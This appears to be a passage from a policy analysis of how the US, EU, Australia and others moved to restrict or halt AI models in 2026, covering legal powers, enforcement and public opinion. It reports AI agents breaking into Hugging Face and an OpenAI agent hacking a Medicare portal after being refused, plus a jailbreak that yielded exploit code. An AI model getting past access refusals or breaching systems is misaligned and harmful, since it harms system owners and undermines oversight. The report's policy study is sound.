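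Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

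### How strong were the grounds?

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but disputed that Fable 5 was unsafe. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

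Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government could easily have checked it, and neither appears to have published evidence against it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the controls.

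Officials were also judging whether they could trust Anthropic. One complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Another source said that Anthropic first dismissed Amazon's report, which the company denies. After the dispute over the South Korean firm, officials had some reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement about who should have access. They may also have been right to act before they had conclusive evidence, since people could have died while the FAA waited for better data on the 737 MAX.

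Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reports, he said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that no other department had to approve it. He named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the body that assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers give little support to the claim that Fable 5 was too easy to misuse.

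The order's legal basis was doubtful too. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access, which is how customers use AI models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before a court could rule on them.

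### Customers and allies

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. There is little public evidence, however, that any of them suffered serious harm. The cyber-defenders who lost Mythos 5 may have suffered more, since Anthropic claims that no other model was as good at their work.

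The order caused more trouble with American allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron used that week's G7 summit in France to seek access to advanced models for "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

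Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, warned in Nolan's article that allies might reduce their dependence on American AI in the long run. Chinese developers could gain from this. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did, and American export controls cannot stop anyone from using them. But Europe was already trying to become less dependent, and the European Commission had published a plan for this on 3 June, nine days before the order.

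In the earlier model, lost trust abroad is mostly a social cost. It may weaken American companies and alliances for years, but French and Canadian voters cannot punish an American official for it. It would therefore deter officials less than an equal loss to American voters or donors.

### Why did the order last only 18 days?

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

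By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to major new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Industry criticism and fear of foreign competition might have forced the government to lift the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that several outlets gave this explanation, but no official has confirmed it. The timing does not fit especially well, since allies and security experts protested within two days and Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 for another two weeks. He also got commitments in return for lifting them. A government that mainly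 wanted to escape the criticism could have lifted the order sooner and asked for less.

The new classifier stopped the technique that Amazon had reported. But if Anthropic's tests are right, blocking it in Fable 5 made the public very little safer, because attackers could have got the same help from older models that stayed on sale throughout. The jailbreak cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users were supposed to have its hacking abilities. Officials let American organisations have that more dangerous model back first, which suggests that they cared more about who was using the models than about the jailbreak.

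The most likely explanation for the quick reversal is that the stated grounds were weak and the government got much of what it wanted anyway. Officials had distrusted Anthropic's decisions about access, and the company had now agreed to consult them earlier. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The order therefore gave the government leverage over future releases that the June executive order had not provided.

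This makes the case a limited test of whether officials would maintain a justified halt. Nobody knows whether they would have kept the halt in place if the model had been clearly dangerous and businesses had relied on it for a year.

### OpenAI's delay

While the controls were in force, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look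 for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them and should not become the default. Perez records that the public release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed it by about two weeks.

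The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that it cared about hacking ability as well as about punishing a company it disliked. It gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. This might look like favouritism, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had accused the company of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. But officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw its models voluntarily before they issued the order. They had less need to compel OpenAI, which had been showing its model to the government for a month and had not yet released it.

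They also show how much officials can do informally. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Iwry calling the result a "backdoor licensing regime". It also cites critics who warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. Informality may also make officials more willing to act, because they do not have to defend a formal order in court.

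### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier feud was over the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. In July 2025 the company won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought current models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and it considered such surveillance a violation of basic rights.

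The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected officials should decide which lawful operations to carry out, because voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but cannot remove the executives of its suppliers. However, a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and by May it had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems.

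On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had never before applied to an American business. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which hold Pentagon contracts and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Hegseth's ban could therefore have done more damage to the company than the June order, although its stated purpose was unrelated to stopping a dangerous model.

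The contract was worth less than 1.5% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, Harris and Cho report that some defence contractors stopped using Claude, but that the dispute also seems to have attracted customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American app store on 28 February. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May.

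Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had based its designations on two procurement laws. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one of the designations and the president's order on 26 March. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and the law on how agencies make decisions. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law.

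The rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its own systems, but it may not order its contractors to stop doing business with the company altogether. This distinction matters for a halt because others can still use a model that the government refuses to buy. The California ruling also shows that a company can win when officials appear to be punishing it for its views, though the final judgment took almost six months.

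### When security and public safety differ

The administration acted within days when it feared foreign access to Mythos, and within hours when its talks with Anthropic over military use broke down. Protecting the American public from an unsafe AI system was not its main aim in either case. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. In February, the government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions meant to protect the public.

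The response to the Hugging Face breach supports the same conclusion. The government issued no halt order, even though the break-in by OpenAI's agents was much better evidence of danger than Amazon's jailbreak. Export-control law was poorly suited to the problem, but the breach also gave no foreign government access to the model, so it did not raise the kind of alarm that had led officials to act in June.

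Security and safety often overlap. A model that helps Chinese spies break into a power company could help an American criminal do it too, and stronger defences against the theft of a dangerous model protect everyone. An official who wants to halt an unsafe system may therefore find it useful to stress the foreign threat, much as Lutnick did in his letter to Anthropic. This would be harder if the main danger were that the system might escape its developer's control in an American data centre.

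Fear of China can also discourage a halt. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump delayed a voluntary reporting scheme for advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead. A few weeks later his administration used a stricter measure, partly to keep a model away from Chinese intelligence. These decisions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a deployment halt, which can keep a model from foreign rivals, from a training halt, which slows an American developer. Officials who care mainly about competition with China will probably accept a deployment halt much more readily.

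The political downside was also unusually small in June. Officials could present the order as tough on China, and the affected company had little support in the administration. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the priority but "our hands were tied", and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Even if that is true, we cannot tell from this case whether the same officials would issue an order against a company the president liked.

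### Could the government compel or seize a lab?

The law treats these powers separately, and none was written to stop an AI model. Export controls can restrict who receives a technology, but because they apply to exports, they give officials only a weak basis for stopping an American lab from training a model that only Americans will use.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to national defence and require companies to put government contracts ahead of other orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs, but Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025. During the dispute in February, Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that this threat contradicted their other one, because they were calling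 Claude both essential to national security and a danger to it.

The act probably does not go that far. It clearly gives the Pentagon priority over other buyers for a product that a company already makes. Making the company build a version without safeguards is a much bigger demand, which no court has approved. The power to direct facilities might be more useful for a halt. A president could assign a lab's computing capacity to defence work and leave too little for its next training run, though a judge might well see this as a pretext.

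The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the main source of emergency economic powers. It lets the president block transactions involving property with some foreign interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. A president could use this against a lab's foreign customers or perhaps its foreign investors, but an American model that escapes human control is not a foreign threat. The act allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack, so the president cannot use it to seize an American-owned lab.

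A president might claim a general power to act in an emergency, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman feared that troops would run short of weapons. He ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. The government returned the mills less than two months after seizing them.

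Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test for such cases. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The June order could fall into the first category, but only if a remotely accessed model counts as an export. A seizure would probably fall into the last. Congress let the government's power to requisition property under the original Defense Production Act lapse in 1953. It had also rejected a proposal for seizure powers before Truman acted, which several justices held against him.

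Congress could pass a law authorising a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. At its market value on 3 December, Anthropic alone would cost $1.63 trillion, more than a fifth of annual federal spending. A temporary order to stop training would be much cheaper. Courts usually require compensation for a restriction on use only when it is severe, so a short halt might cost the government nothing.

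### Proposals for a government AI project

Some people think the government should run advanced AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would start a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect such a powerful technology from spies or control it safely. Later that year, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

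A single project could end the race that gives each American lab a reason to release models too early. It could also use military-grade security to prevent theft. A halt would be simpler in one respect, because the government could stop its own work without a new statute or a lawsuit. The scheme described earlier, in which any member of a centralised project's technical staff could stop a training run, depends on this direct control.

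But the people in charge would also have to want to stop. A government that had staked its security on its own AI project might find that project harder to halt than a private company's, especially if it believed China was close behind. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which is partly why Congress split it up in 1974. Secrecy would also keep outside researchers from finding dangers that officials had missed or ignored.

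A national project could also concentrate too much power. If a president controlled the country's only highly capable AI systems, Congress and rival companies might be unable to resist their misuse. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, but the managers of a government project would answer to the officials who wanted the surveillance.

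In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice an American bid for AI dominance and might sabotage it or escalate the conflict. Even if they are wrong about sabotage, a military project would make it harder to agree on a halt with China, because neither country would want foreign inspectors inside such a project.

Partial ownership avoids some of these problems. The Trump administration showed it was willing to own part of a major technology company in 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Shares would give the public some of the profits from AI, but they would also give the Treasury a reason to protect the company's value. If the government held 10% of Anthropic at its December price, a halt that cut the share price by a third would cost taxpayers about $54 billion.

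A golden share would involve less money. It gives its holder a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. The administration obtained one in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker in 2025. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government block a training run or a release under the company's own rules. Officials would still have to choose to use the veto, and they could also use it to demand a model with fewer limits on military use.

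## Do governments stop foreign AI firms more readily than their own?

A government that owned shares in a lab would lose money by halting it, but a foreign regulator has less at stake. If Italy blocks an American chatbot, Italians lose the service, but most of the lost profit and investment is American. Unless the home government can retaliate, foreign regulators are therefore likely to act before it does, as they did in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX.

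In the invented example, the official declined a halt that would have avoided a harm of 2, because its costs came to 2.5. An official abroad who faced costs of only 1 for the same halt would order it. But if the firm's home government threatened tariffs that added 1.5 to those costs, the total would again be 2.5 and the official abroad would decline.

### Bans on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's data and did not check users' ages.

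OpenAI cut off access from Italy the next day. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but the Garante kept it in force and published conditions for lifting it. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

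Italy's ban on ChatGPT may have done little economic harm. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version of the study, with more programmers, they found that less experienced programmers produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

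The Garante moved faster against China's DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's reply probably explains the difference in outcome more than its nationality does, since OpenAI negotiated and was back within a month.

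Other regulators have restricted foreign chatbots. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children.

| Order | Legal ground | Speed | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Data protection | 10 days after the leak | Access from Italy | 4 weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Data protection | 2 days after first questions | Processing of Italians' data | No announced end |
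| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Data protection | About 2 weeks after first questions | New downloads | 10 weeks |
| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Online content law | Within weeks of the first reports | Local access | 12 days |
| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Online content law | Within weeks of the first reports | Local access | 3 weeks |

Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds but let the public keep using it. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal and left them to decide whether to remove it.

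These cases show that regulators will act quickly against foreign AI products, including American ones. But none of the regulators acted because a model might escape human control, and the bans on ChatGPT and Grok were short.

### Have European developers had gentler treatment?

A test for favouritism would require one authority to face the same problem at a domestic firm and a foreign one. Italy has no chatbot developer of OpenAI's size. Europe's best candidate for the domestic firm is Mistral, the French maker of the chatbot Le Chat, so the authority to watch is France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL.

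In February 2025 a lawyer complained to the CNIL that Le Chat's free users could not opt out of having Mistral train on their conversations. Mistral extended the opt-out to them, and the CNIL announced no order against the company. But the CNIL had also received complaints about ChatGPT in 2023 and did not suspend it either. Two cases are far too few to show whether governments stop foreign firms more readily, particularly as Le Chat has many fewer users than ChatGPT.

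The Garante has been strict with Italian organisations in other fields. In February 2024 it fined Enel Energia €79 million for failing to protect customers' data from telemarketers. The fine was five times the one it gave OpenAI, even though the Italian state is Enel's largest shareholder. But a fine is much milder than a halt, so this does not show that the Garante would shut down an Italian chatbot.

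Governments' support for European developers is easier to see in lawmaking. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the most general models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter treatment. The final law kept binding rules for both European and foreign developers.

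### The European Commission's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, designed for use in sequence:

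- The office can demand documents and other information from a developer.
- If these are insufficient, or its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code.
- It can require the developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The third power, which includes a deployment halt, leaves officials a lot of discretion. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may" request these measures where they are "necessary and appropriate", so officials could lawfully do nothing, as they could under the proposed American Kill Switch Act.

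A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Using the previous year's revenue keeps the maximum low for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's largest possible fine in 2026, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about $138 million, less than it earned in a day in the third quarter. By 2027 the maximum would exceed $1 billion. A withdrawal order would still matter more to a lab with many European customers.

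### How the Commission has used them

The Commission began by requesting information. By 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so it did not exempt European developers. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests, one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and another about security, outside testing and monitoring. Recipients of the second group included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission has not named these developers.

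In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both had volunteered documents, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

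Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that her officials had learned of some from the press. She also said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

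It may not have the legal power to do much more about these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some specialists disagree. The Kill Switch Act has much the same gap for testing before release.

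The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reports that it had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

By early December the Commission had not publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and had announced no fine under these powers. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it is reluctant to use them. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. In November, campaigners and researchers wrote to European leaders urging them to follow up the information requests with evaluations, and with fines and market removal if needed.

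The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies wherever the developer is based, but it costs the leading labs little because they don't depend on such products.

### The price of acting against American firms

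The United States has threatened to retaliate against European regulation of its technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. On 5 December the European Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million. Eleven days later, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in America.

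On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules. In the earlier model, tariffs are mostly a social cost because exporters and their workers bear them, whereas a visa ban affects the banned person directly. A serving official could reasonably expect to be banned too.

The Supreme Court weakened the tariff threat in February 2026 by ruling that the emergency-powers act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The president can still impose them under other trade laws, though some require an investigation first.

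Europe also depends on the companies it regulates. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market. In May 2026 Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). At the time the Commission could not require companies to give it access to a model, even for inspection. It relied on them to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. A regulator that needs a lab's model to defend its own networks has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

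The clearest case of American pressure changing what regulators did involves a tax. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American companies. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and said it was doing so to restart the talks. That stated reason is much better evidence of the pressure's effect than the timing alone.

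In Europe, the evidence points to a short delay in enforcement. The Commission had planned to fine Google over its advertising business at the start of September 2025. Press reports said that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the decision because he was worried about a trade agreement with Washington. Within days, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion.

The evidence is weaker for the AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The American government had criticised these rules, but European companies, including Mistral, had also publicly asked for a pause. The postponement did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the powers that matter most to the American labs.

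The Commission has also kept acting against American platforms. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from financial scams, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026). The finding is preliminary, and Meta can contest it. American threats have therefore not stopped European enforcement in general. Officials could still be more cautious about withdrawing a model than about fining a platform, because European businesses would lose access to the model.

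### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has dealt with both a Chinese developer and an American one. On 4 February 2025, it ordered government agencies to remove DeepSeek from their devices, about two weeks after the company released the model that made it famous. The government cited a security risk, although there was no known break-in.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests, the agent hacked in and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

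Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

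Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the taskforce was also to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The breach strengthened the case for an AI safety law, which the government may introduce in 2027. The government announced no ban on OpenAI's products, even on government devices.

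Australia restricted China's DeepSeek over a possible danger but did not restrict America's OpenAI after one of its agents hacked a Medicare web portal. Leniency toward an ally's companies could explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Officials feared that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and removing its app from government devices addressed that fear directly. The Medicare agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so removing ChatGPT would not have stopped it. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

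Australia may also have feared angering Washington. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the country's technology rules, including a ban on social media for children under 16, had already angered the American government. But Australia adopted those rules anyway, so it is not easily deterred, and no public evidence shows that it considered banning OpenAI and gave up the idea under American pressure.

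### What can a foreign halt reach?

A regulator can order a foreign developer to stop offering a model to people in the regulator's country, but even that works imperfectly. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that more Italians used tools to get around blocks while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

A company with no local business may ignore an order to stop. In 2021 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, told Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. The CNIL fined Clearview €20 million the next year, then another €5.2 million for still not complying.

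Regulators usually cannot stop a foreign lab from training models, but they can sometimes deny it some of its data. In 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator got Meta to pause plans to train its AI on Europeans' posts, and went to court to stop X from training Grok on its European users' posts. The regulator acted even though Ireland relies heavily on taxes from American technology companies. Meta started training on the posts about a year later, and both companies could train on other data in the meantime.

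This limit can make a ban less useful to a foreign government. Suppose a country would suffer a twentieth of the harm in the invented example, so a worldwide halt would spare it only 0.1. If the harm comes from how its own residents use the model, a local ban might secure most of that benefit. If the harm comes from an agent that escapes during a test in California, a local ban would prevent almost none of it, so even a very small cost would be a good reason not to order one.

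The EU has more leverage than a single country because its market is large. A lab might change a model everywhere to avoid losing its European customers. It could also release the model in Europe later or not at all, as Meta did with one of its Llama models in 2024. The AI Office would then lose most of its authority over that model, while the lab kept using it in the United States.

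## Can public support offset the political cost of a halt?

Only US officials can order an American lab to stop training a model in the United States, and they answer, directly or through the president, to American voters. Most of those voters tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. If they would reward an official for slowing it down, the political cost of a halt would be lower.

A small amount of public approval might be enough to persuade an official to order a halt. In the invented example, the official declined because the costs of a halt were 0.5 greater than the harm it would avoid, so approval worth slightly more than 0.5 would reverse the decision. But few Americans vote based on candidates' views on dangerous models, so even this much approval may be hard to get. Voters have been much more willing to punish officials over data centres.

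### What Americans want

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC later asked a similar question and got 64%, 27% and 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys, but this apparently didn't make many more people think AI was moving too fast.

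YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September, just after several lab executives had called for a slower pace of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents generally wanted slower development but that very few wanted to stop AI completely. That view is compatible with a six-week training halt but not with closing a lab.

The parties differ less on AI than on most issues. In a late-May survey by the Economist and YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans agreed. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who in September rejected calls for a slowdown, though differences between the two polls could also explain the lower Republican figure. Republicans' views probably matter most to officials in his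 administration.

Voters may also doubt that the government would use a halt well. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to handle it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). So someone who wants AI to slow down could still suspect the motives behind a particular halt order.

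### How the answers change when pollsters mention China

Pollsters can ask about caution on AI with or without mentioning its drawbacks. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose careful development. The question did not say that this might cause the United States to lose its lead.

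Napolitan News Service (2026) did mention that cost in March, when it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead. Even then, a plurality of 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure.

Two other polls come from organisations with a political leaning. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a post by Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, reports that voters consistently preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group, measured support for the fastest possible AI development before and after raising the threat from China. Support rose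 to 33%, which the group called a 14% increase. That could mean a rise from 19%, if the group meant percentage points, or from 29%, if it meant a relative increase, but most people still did not want the fastest development.

Many Americans care about international competition in AI. In June, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Older people and Republicans cared most. CBS found that most people thought the country must develop AI faster than China. But when AP-NORC asked about government priorities, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

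Many people also misjudge which country is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was, although American models were six or seven months ahead in tests. An official who halted a lab might have to convince voters that the United States was ahead and had time to pause.

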